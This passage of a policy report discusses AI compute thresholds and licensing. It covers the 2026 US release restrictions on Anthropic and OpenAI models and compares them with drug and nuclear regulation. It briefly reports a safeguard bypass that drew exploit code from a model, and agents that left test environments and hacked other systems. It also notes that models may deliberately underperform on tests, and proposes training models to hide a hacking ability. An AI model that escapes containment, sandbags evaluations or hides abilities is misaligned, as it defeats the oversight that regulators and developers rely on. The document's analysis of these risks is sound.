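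How a compute threshold should change as training becomes more efficient depends on what the rule is for. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of reports for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) ask whether regulators want to learn what is coming or to capture every model with a given ability. They favor learning what is coming, and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That approach suits a reporting law, but a license meant to keep an ability off the market needs a threshold that falls as the compute required for that ability falls.

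### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* compares fixed thresholds with thresholds that move with the largest training run. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 percent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divide the training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

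| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 (total by year's end) | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 (total by year's end) | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27 (total by year's end) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run (new that year) | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The totals above the fixed threshold of 10^26 imply about 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028. An agency able to test 15 models a year would fall behind with that threshold but could keep up with the moving one. The median for the moving threshold is steady, but the forecast is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 35 models in 2028.

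So far, the forecast for 10^26 looks high. Even its low estimate was 12 models by the end of 2026, but CSIS had found only three by May. Undisclosed training runs may explain some of the difference. Developers may also have put more compute into other uses than Kumar and Manning assumed. Estimates of the share of compute that goes to training vary widely, and one that Kumar and Manning cite is 90 percent for 2024.

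Counts of existing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP differ. Kumar and Manning reported about 30 in April 2025, while CSIS found about 18 a year later. Both relied on Epoch AI's estimates, so the count probably depends heavily on which models and estimates are included. A regulator should settle the count before using it to justify changing the threshold.

### Lowering or raising the threshold

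A legislature could write a schedule into the law, such as cutting the threshold to a third each year, or tell an agency to base each cut on measured gains in efficiency. Estimates of those gains differ so much that either could easily choose the wrong rate. If the schedule assumed that the compute needed for an ability fell threefold each year, but it actually fell tenfold, the threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10^24, while producing the ability would take only 10^23. If the schedule instead cut the threshold too fast, the law would cover $100,000 training runs that couldn't produce the ability.

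The main drawback of lowering the threshold is that the rules would cover more developers. In Kumar and Manning's data, 4 models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2023, 19 had passed 10^24 and 54 had passed 10^23. The database includes only notable models, so it undercounts those at the lower levels.

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold never needs to fall faster than efficiency improves, and may be able to fall more slowly. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws. Regulators may also learn that models they covered as a precaution are harmless, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

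Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Their report, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds* and also co-written by Lennart Heim, argues that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission would base the change mainly on how many models are covered and how many its AI Office can examine. The AI Office would lose automatic oversight of any model between the two thresholds, including GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations is right.

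The recommendation also fits poorly with the goal of examining 10 to 20 models. CSIS counts about 18 known models above the existing threshold and only three above the proposed one. Kumar and Manning forecast that 10^26 would cover about 24 models by the end of 2026, which is closer to the goal than three is. The case for raising the threshold is therefore weak unless many more models have passed 10^26 than outsiders can identify.

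Europe could instead add a tier, as the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes. The law would presume a "severe" systemic risk for models above a higher compute threshold. Developers of these models would have to limit dangerous abilities during training and prevent inherently hazardous weights from spreading before release. This would concentrate the strictest duties on a few companies while keeping the existing duties for everyone else, but the Commission would have to keep another threshold up to date.

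### Tying the threshold to the largest run

If the threshold is set at one tenth of the largest training run, nobody has to vote on a new number. But the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which leading developers no longer publish. The regulator would need confidential reports from all of them and some way to check those reports.

A single unusually large run would also raise the threshold for everyone. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, just under the estimate for GPT-5. A developer that trained one model with 10^27 operations would exempt all its later models below 10^26. Erben and colleagues suggest using the growth trend across frontier models to reduce the influence of any single run.

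Developers also need to know the threshold before they start training. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator sets a threshold based on the largest existing model and applies it to all models trained over the next three months. Companies would then have a fixed number to plan around, though the threshold might change during a long training run.

Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best. A rule based on that definition would cover the leading open-weight models, however little compute they took to train, because they are usually only months behind. An agency would have to update the comparison as new models appeared, using tests that developers hadn't trained their models to pass. But the rule would stop covering models with older abilities, even dangerous ones. In the three-year example,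 a model that only matched the original dangerous model would be three years behind the frontier, so nobody would have to examine it.

### Adding revenue, spending or benchmark tests

Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with other tests, and can require developers to meet every test or only one. For their heavier duties, the state laws require both a compute and a revenue threshold to be met, and adding the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies covered. To cover an efficient model trained below the compute threshold, a law has to make the second test sufficient by itself.

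An added test can create a gap in coverage, as it did in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft's definition of a frontier developer included a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. As the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, a lab with plenty of investors' money and no revenue could then have trained frontier models without any obligations under the draft. The bill as introduced removed the revenue test from its lowest tier and added AI spending to the criteria for the higher ones. By the post's estimate, the top tier would cover roughly five companies.

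Legislators or an agency could update these amounts using companies' accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the amounts to need fewer updates than a compute threshold would. The main drawback is that money is an even less direct sign of danger than compute.

The EU's criteria are alternatives, so the Commission can place a model in the top tier because of its abilities, the quality of its training data or the number of people who use it. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users reflects how widely a fault could spread, but it is useless before release and little help in assessing a model that might be stolen.

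Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government mandatory access to frontier models for testing, and would define those models by what they can do instead of by a compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This definition doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But officials need test results to know whom the law covers, and a developer might avoid running the tests. Regulators could use compute to catch some of these cases. Erben and colleagues propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported training compute.

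### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to decide which models to examine, and tests to decide what developers must do. A company planning a run above the threshold would notify the regulator, take precautions against theft, and evaluate the model's abilities and risks. The company would have to add safeguards if the model reached a set level of dangerous ability, and could drop the precautions if it didn't. The EU's law already works partly this way, because a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

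Under this design, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing instead of waiting a long time for a license. Regulators can therefore set the threshold well below the level at which they expect danger. In the three-year example, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover the ability for about two years. The regulator would still have to lower the threshold eventually, but would have time to gather evidence first.

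Heim and Koessler considered effective compute, which adjusts the count of operations for better training methods, but advised regulators against using it for now. Officials would have to choose a measure of performance, obtain companies' secret methods and wait until the model was trained. A simple count of operations avoids these problems, and its inaccuracy does less harm when the model is tested afterward.

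The regulator would update the threshold and independent testers would update the tests, based on results from models they had already examined. The system's main weakness is that it depends on tests that aren't yet good enough. Small changes in a prompt can alter the results, and testers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer may also choose easy tests, and even when the tests are hard, a model may deliberately do badly.

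Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the leading companies define dangerous abilities differently. OpenAI's threshold for hacking is based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much harm it would add, so the same model could cross one without crossing the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no hacking threshold.

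To compare the companies, Anterola and colleagues convert their thresholds into the harm expected each year from one kind of attack:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the chance of success to 2 percent, expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The calculation then adjusts this figure for how people get access to the model. If strict access controls cut the added harm to a tenth, the figure would be $20 million. For open weights, the figure could exceed $200 million, because users can remove the safeguards.

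This would give regulators a common standard for hacking, but it would not yet be reliable because Anterola and colleagues had to choose most of the values themselves. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. An agency could still use compute to select models for biological testing, but it would have to decide what counts as failing without a defensible threshold.

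### Counting more of the compute

Another response is to count compute that current rules leave out. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Later stages usually used around 1 percent as much, yet could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Adding that 1 percent to the total would hardly have helped regulators notice the improvement.

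Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final model's parameters. This approach makes more sense now that developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. For distillation, their rule would count the compute a fixed teacher model uses to guide the student, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. If a developer combined ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train, the rule would count 10^25 for the result, not 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute.

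Regulators would have to use developers' technical records to revise the rules' definitions as training methods changed. The main drawback is complexity, because every exception gives developers a reason to shift work into the exempt category.

Inference compute is harder to add to the total, since a developer doesn't know in advance how long people will run a model. A company's total inference compute also depends mostly on how popular its product is. The amount used on a single task is a better guide to what the model can do, so a regulator could instead specify how much inference compute testers must use.

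Ansari would add oversight of models while they run. Of the 20 methods Ansari reviews, 15 rely on technology that major providers already use. Cloud companies and model providers would collect the data, and regulators would update the rules. Monitoring individual queries would intrude on users' privacy far more than counting chip-hours does. None of the methods is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

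A rule could also count all the compute a company uses for research. That would cover a developer that kept every training run just below the threshold while using thousands of experiments to improve its methods. The regulator could use billing records to set the total that triggers the rule, and raise it as companies bought more chips. But it would have to separate compute used for experiments from compute used to serve customers. If a company owned its chips, officials would also need sensors or inspectors to check its reported usage.

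### Limiting research that makes training cheaper

All of these rules are meant to keep up with falling compute needs. Governments could instead try to slow the fall by restricting research, as MIRI's draft treaty would. Scher examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, but does not decide which research to ban.

Small experiments are the hardest to stop, because many useful innovations take about 10^21 operations or less to develop, which costs roughly $1,000 at MIRI's price. But many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers need bigger experiments to find out which ones are worth using. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting these bigger experiments.

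Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant expertise, and guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If it fell to 10 percent and efficiency gains slowed in proportion, the compute needed for an ability would fall by about 10 percent a year instead of by two-thirds. The ability in the earlier example would still require about 7 × 10^25 operations after three years, so a compute threshold would last much longer. Proportional slowing is a generous assumption, however, because AI systems may soon do most of this research, and people can easily copy and hide them.

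Under an international agreement, a technical body would have to keep revising the list of banned research. Its evidence might come from whistleblowers, automated reviews of companies' code, and full-time auditors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The drawbacks are severe, since governments would be policing ideas as well as machines, and would block some research that makes useful AI cheaper. Such a ban is hard to justify for a reporting law, and makes sense mainly for people who already accept the case for a worldwide halt.

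### Preparing for abilities that will spread

If an ability is likely to spread regardless of the rule, officials can use the time before it spreads to prepare defenses such as software fixes and screening of DNA orders. The agencies responsible for each sector would update these defenses based on tests of frontier models and real incidents.

These measures can also partly resolve the dilemma over where to set the threshold. If older models can no longer break into updated networks, regulators have evidence to justify ending oversight of those models and can concentrate on newer ones. Without that evidence, raising the threshold only reduces the agency's workload.

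The cost is that society pays for protection even if an attack never comes, and defenders who update slowly will remain exposed.

### Who has the power to change the threshold

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it. Existing laws and bills differ mainly in how much discretion they give an agency to make those updates.

| Law or bill | Who decides | What they can change | When |
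|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The threshold, in either direction, and additional benchmarks | When necessary |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Secretary of the new AI department | The threshold | Every year |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Congress, on a proposal from the energy secretary | The whole definition of an advanced system | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | The threshold, but only upward | No fixed schedule |

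Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art." The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is a rule that it writes and that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, the provision contains no automatic formula, so the Commission has to decide when to change the thresholds and by how much.

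The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may be a mistake, because cheaper computing lets more companies afford a training run of 10^25 operations but doesn't make the resulting model more dangerous. They also interpret the Act's top tier as covering whichever models are at or above the current frontier. If they are right, the Commission could easily justify raising the threshold as the frontier advances, but would find it harder to justify lowering it to keep covering an old ability that takes less compute to reach.

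The EU's threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026. In October 2025, the Commission's research service published the advice to raise it, with a disclaimer that the advice was not the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues also want the Commission to review the threshold twice a year. If the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold between such reviews, so even a prompt regulator would need a margin of safety.

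Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the secretary could adjust the threshold once a year, which would work better if training became three times more efficient each year than if it became ten times more efficient. The bill would also create a board of AI experts to advise the department. Because one official would hold this power, the threshold could change quickly in either direction. A secretary who opposed licensing could raise it until it covered almost nobody.

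At the other extreme, S. 2938 would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but according to the text in AGORA, it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That normally requires a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. The secretary could propose replacing the compute threshold, for example with a test of abilities, and would have to send Congress an updated plan for federal oversight every year. If Congress never acted, the threshold would remain at 10^26 operations for the program's seven years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 5 × 10^22 by the end.

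The European procedure is a reasonable compromise because legislators can block a bad change without having to approve every update. An American law could let the agency's new threshold take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passed a law to block it. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary more freedom than S. 2938 gives the energy secretary, but only to raise the threshold.

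## Whether governments can run an approval system well

An agency that can adjust a compute threshold still has to make good decisions about the models above it. Critics of licensing expect those decisions to be slow, poorly informed and biased toward large companies. Supporters think officials can learn the job, as they did with medicines and nuclear reactors. Until 2026 there was little direct evidence for either view. In June of that year, the US government restricted two companies' newest models within two weeks of each other, without a licensing law.

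### The American release controls of 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that alarmed officials. By May, every major American developer had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release. The center had already completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware.

Some officials had compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI," Tech Policy Press reports, but the executive order President Trump signed on June 2 disclaimed mandatory licensing. Companies had worried that a long government review would delay their products. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the final order shortened the early access period to 30 days. It names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those said to have opposed the earlier draft. Industry therefore influenced the rules before they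 took effect.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials required permission for a release even though the framework was meant to be voluntary, a developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

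Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the directive did very little to limit what hackers could do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

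The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26, then lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

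While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on June 26, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

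The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited release began.

In early August the White House said the voluntary framework was finished, but didn't publish it. The order didn't classify the framework itself, but an official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that, according to a person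 familiar with the briefing, officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk."

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the United Kingdom because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

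On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding." The accord says lawmakers may eventually want to turn these steps into law. Until they do, a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

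### Was this a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that no single step created a license. It argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The government had just forced a rival's models off the market, so OpenAI had reason to treat a request as an order. Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of R Street calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

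After reports that OpenAI had received a green light, an administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary.

That answer is plausible for GPT-5.6 but not for Anthropic's models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter ending the controls said a license was "no longer required" to export the models or share them with foreigners. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." So for 18 days Anthropic needed a license to serve foreigners, and in practice it couldn't serve anyone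 without one. Nobody has shown that the government would have punished OpenAI for refusing, so calling OpenAI's case licensing requires inferring the government's intentions.

None of these decisions depended on training compute. A reported weakness in Fable's safeguards prompted the directive, and general worry about hacking prompted the request to OpenAI. But officials have to apply a standard based on ability consistently, and if Anthropic's tests were right, models with the same ability stayed on the market, including one with open weights.

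### Speed without procedure

American officials acted against Fable within three days of its release and settled both cases in less than three weeks, so the usual complaint that regulators are slow doesn't fit the American record. But the officials acted without the safeguards that normally accompany such power.

| Decision | Published standard | Reasons given | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
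| Export directive, June 12 | None | No specifics in the letter | None announced | Little scope for ordinary court review |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 26 | None | General security concerns | None announced | None, since officially voluntary |
| August framework | Unpublished | Unknown | Up to 30 days of access | No enforceable rights under the order |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary must justify the order at a hearing | 45 days, then 90 for a final order | Hearing, then federal court |

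Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department has often used that law to tell chip companies privately that they need a license for a particular customer. Applying it to every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented. The act also exempts most decisions made under it from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court.

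Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the government was fair. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and the two were fighting in court. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion, since it suggests that officials were worried about hacking more generally. But Anthropic received a binding order rather than a request, and no published standard explains the difference. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same.

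Smaller developers were not present when officials presented the framework, and Nolan reports that they fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Excluding open-weight models from the framework spares their developers a review but also excludes the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials.

The testing center is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In the forecast by Kumar and Manning described earlier, about 15 new models a year use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Even if the center spent its whole budget testing these models, it would have only about $670,000 for each. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing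 its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring more money, but those ties could also make it harder for staff to report a result the president doesn't want.

### Powers to block a model in Congress and Europe

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar are the senators negotiating a power to block AI releases. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Stan reports, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer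 was taking reasonable precautions. The senators had not released any text as of mid-September.

A separate Senate proposal would give the government 45 days of access before a release. That is longer than either of the June restrictions lasted, but a developer could use much of the time to prepare its launch. Early access wouldn't catch every problem. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's institute and private testers attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. They presumably missed Amazon's technique or thought it unimportant. A system that only reviews models before release would therefore probably have approved Fable, and officials would still have needed a way to respond afterward.

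A House bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government act after an AI system is released. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Waiting for a catastrophe avoids most false alarms but works poorly when the harm can't be undone.

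Since August 2, 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it has to give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

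The first uses of these powers concern accidents during testing. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as December. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a released model but do little about a dangerous one still inside the company. These inquiries will show whether the Commission can investigate competently, but not whether it could decide on a release in a few weeks.

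### What drug approval achieved and what it cost

Drug regulators have made thousands of approval decisions, so researchers can estimate the harm done by approving dangerous drugs and by delaying or rejecting good ones. The best-known success is the US refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, withheld approval in 1960 and 1961 because the safety evidence was inadequate. The FDA found only 17 American cases, mostly from samples that doctors had received for trials.

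Kelsey had to work around the law to do this. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she repeatedly declared the company's application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. A less stubborn official might have allowed the drug onto the market. Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that their drugs work.

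The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He found little sign that the average new drug had become more effective, and concluded that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since the number of new drugs also fell in other countries. But the study supports the critics' point that an overcautious regulator can harm patients.

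In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, on the condition that the agency met deadlines for reviewing drugs. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away about 56,000 years of life, as an extreme upper limit. On those figures, slow review before 1992 did more harm than faster review did afterward.

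Deadlines caused a different problem. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed the data in an earlier study by Carpenter, and difficult applications may take longer to review. Still, one would expect this pattern if reviewers cut their work short to meet deadlines.

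The fees also make the FDA depend on the companies it regulates, which now pay for most of its drug reviews. But the companies pay whether or not the agency approves a particular drug, and they can't choose their reviewer. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let developers choose their verifiers.

### What nuclear licensing achieved and what it cost

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in that regulators have to prevent rare disasters they can't study in a trial. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. Licensing probably deserves some of the credit, but so do reactor designers and operators, and disasters are too rare to show how much each contributed.

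The United States also found it hard to promote an industry and regulate it at the same time. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power. Congress then split it and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the pressure to protect companies' profits continued. In 2001, NRC staff suspected that parts of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio were cracking and wanted it inspected by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown.

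Approving a new reactor design can take many years. NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million on the application. That November, NuScale and a group of utilities canceled the first planned plant, whose expected costs had risen sharply. In 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

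When a country builds fewer reactors, it usually burns more coal or gas. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. A safety rule that stops a reactor can therefore easily cause more deaths than it prevents. But licensing isn't the only reason reactors became so expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American construction costs from 1976 to 1987. Safety rules caused some of that increase, and poor management caused some.

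### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug reviewer has trials that compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and the molecule stays the same for as long as the company sells it. AI developers, by contrast, change their models every few weeks, attackers keep looking for new ways around the safeguards, and the victims may be people who never used the product. No trial can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the biology trial described earlier covered only one kind of misuse.

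A nuclear reactor stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it for decades, whereas a thief can copy an AI model's weights in hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also spends close to $1 billion a year, about 100 times the budget of the AI testing center, regulating a technology whose physics its staff understand well.

The greatest difference is that decisions about AI go out of date sooner, so an AI regulator could copy the procedures of the FDA and the NRC but would have to work faster. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier, so an AI review of that length would often end after anyone could download a model of similar general ability. NuScale waited six years for the NRC's decision. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of more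 than 700 in that time.

Delay may also do less harm in AI than in medicine. A dying patient may have no alternative to an unapproved drug, while people who couldn't use Fable in June could use Anthropic's previous model. This argument is weaker for security staff who needed the best model to find flaws before attackers did, and for researchers whose work on a disease slowed down.

### A better approval system

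Officials should publish the standard they apply, even if they keep the exact tests secret so that attackers and developers can't study them. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, is drafting a scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The companies shouldn't have the final say over a scale used to judge them, but the first criterion would have been useful in June because it would have required officials to check, before they acted or soon afterward, whether other models could do the same thing.

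A company also needs written reasons so it knows what to fix. Where the evidence is secret, officials could explain it to company staff with security clearances and publish a summary later. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override restrictions, whichever law the government uses to impose them. Covering every law matters because a careful new statute would achieve little if the Commerce Department could keep using export controls instead.

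The drug cases support deadlines, as long as missing one doesn't mean automatic approval. A sensible rule would give officials 30 or 45 days before release, and one short extension if they published the reason. A senior official would then have to decide personally. After release, an emergency order could take effect at once but expire unless the government justified it to a judge, much as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

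Testers should work for an agency that isn't also trying to help American AI companies win customers, which is a reason to move them out of the Commerce Department. Their director could have a fixed term, and they could be allowed to publish their results without White House approval. Fees could pay for a much larger staff if every large developer paid into a common fund and none could choose its examiner. ARI also wants evaluation results to be published and the government to approve any private testers.

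These features make a regulator fairer and more competent, but they can't make up for a lack of good tests. If nobody can measure a danger, a longer review delays the decision, and the regulator still has to guess.

### A record that would settle the dispute

The government could start by publishing the details of decisions it has already made, including what Amazon's technique did, when officials learned of it, which other models they compared, and what the additional tests of GPT-5.6 found. If the tests revealed serious problems that the companies then fixed, the June restrictions would look much better.

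To help later reviews, an agency could record when a developer submitted a model, when officials decided and why, and what safeguards changed as a result. Six months after each decision, independent researchers could check whether approved models had caused harm and whether models similar to the refused ones had become available elsewhere without causing harm. This would count both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals, though refusals would be harder to judge because nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done.

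At about 15 models a year, that record would grow slowly and might contain no disasters. Testing the regulator directly would be faster. Researchers could train 20 small models, secretly teach ten of them to hide a hacking ability, and give the agency 30 days to identify those ten. Finding nine and wrongly flagging one other would give people some reason to trust the agency's approvals. If it did no better than chance, its licenses would be weak evidence of safety, even if its procedures were fair.
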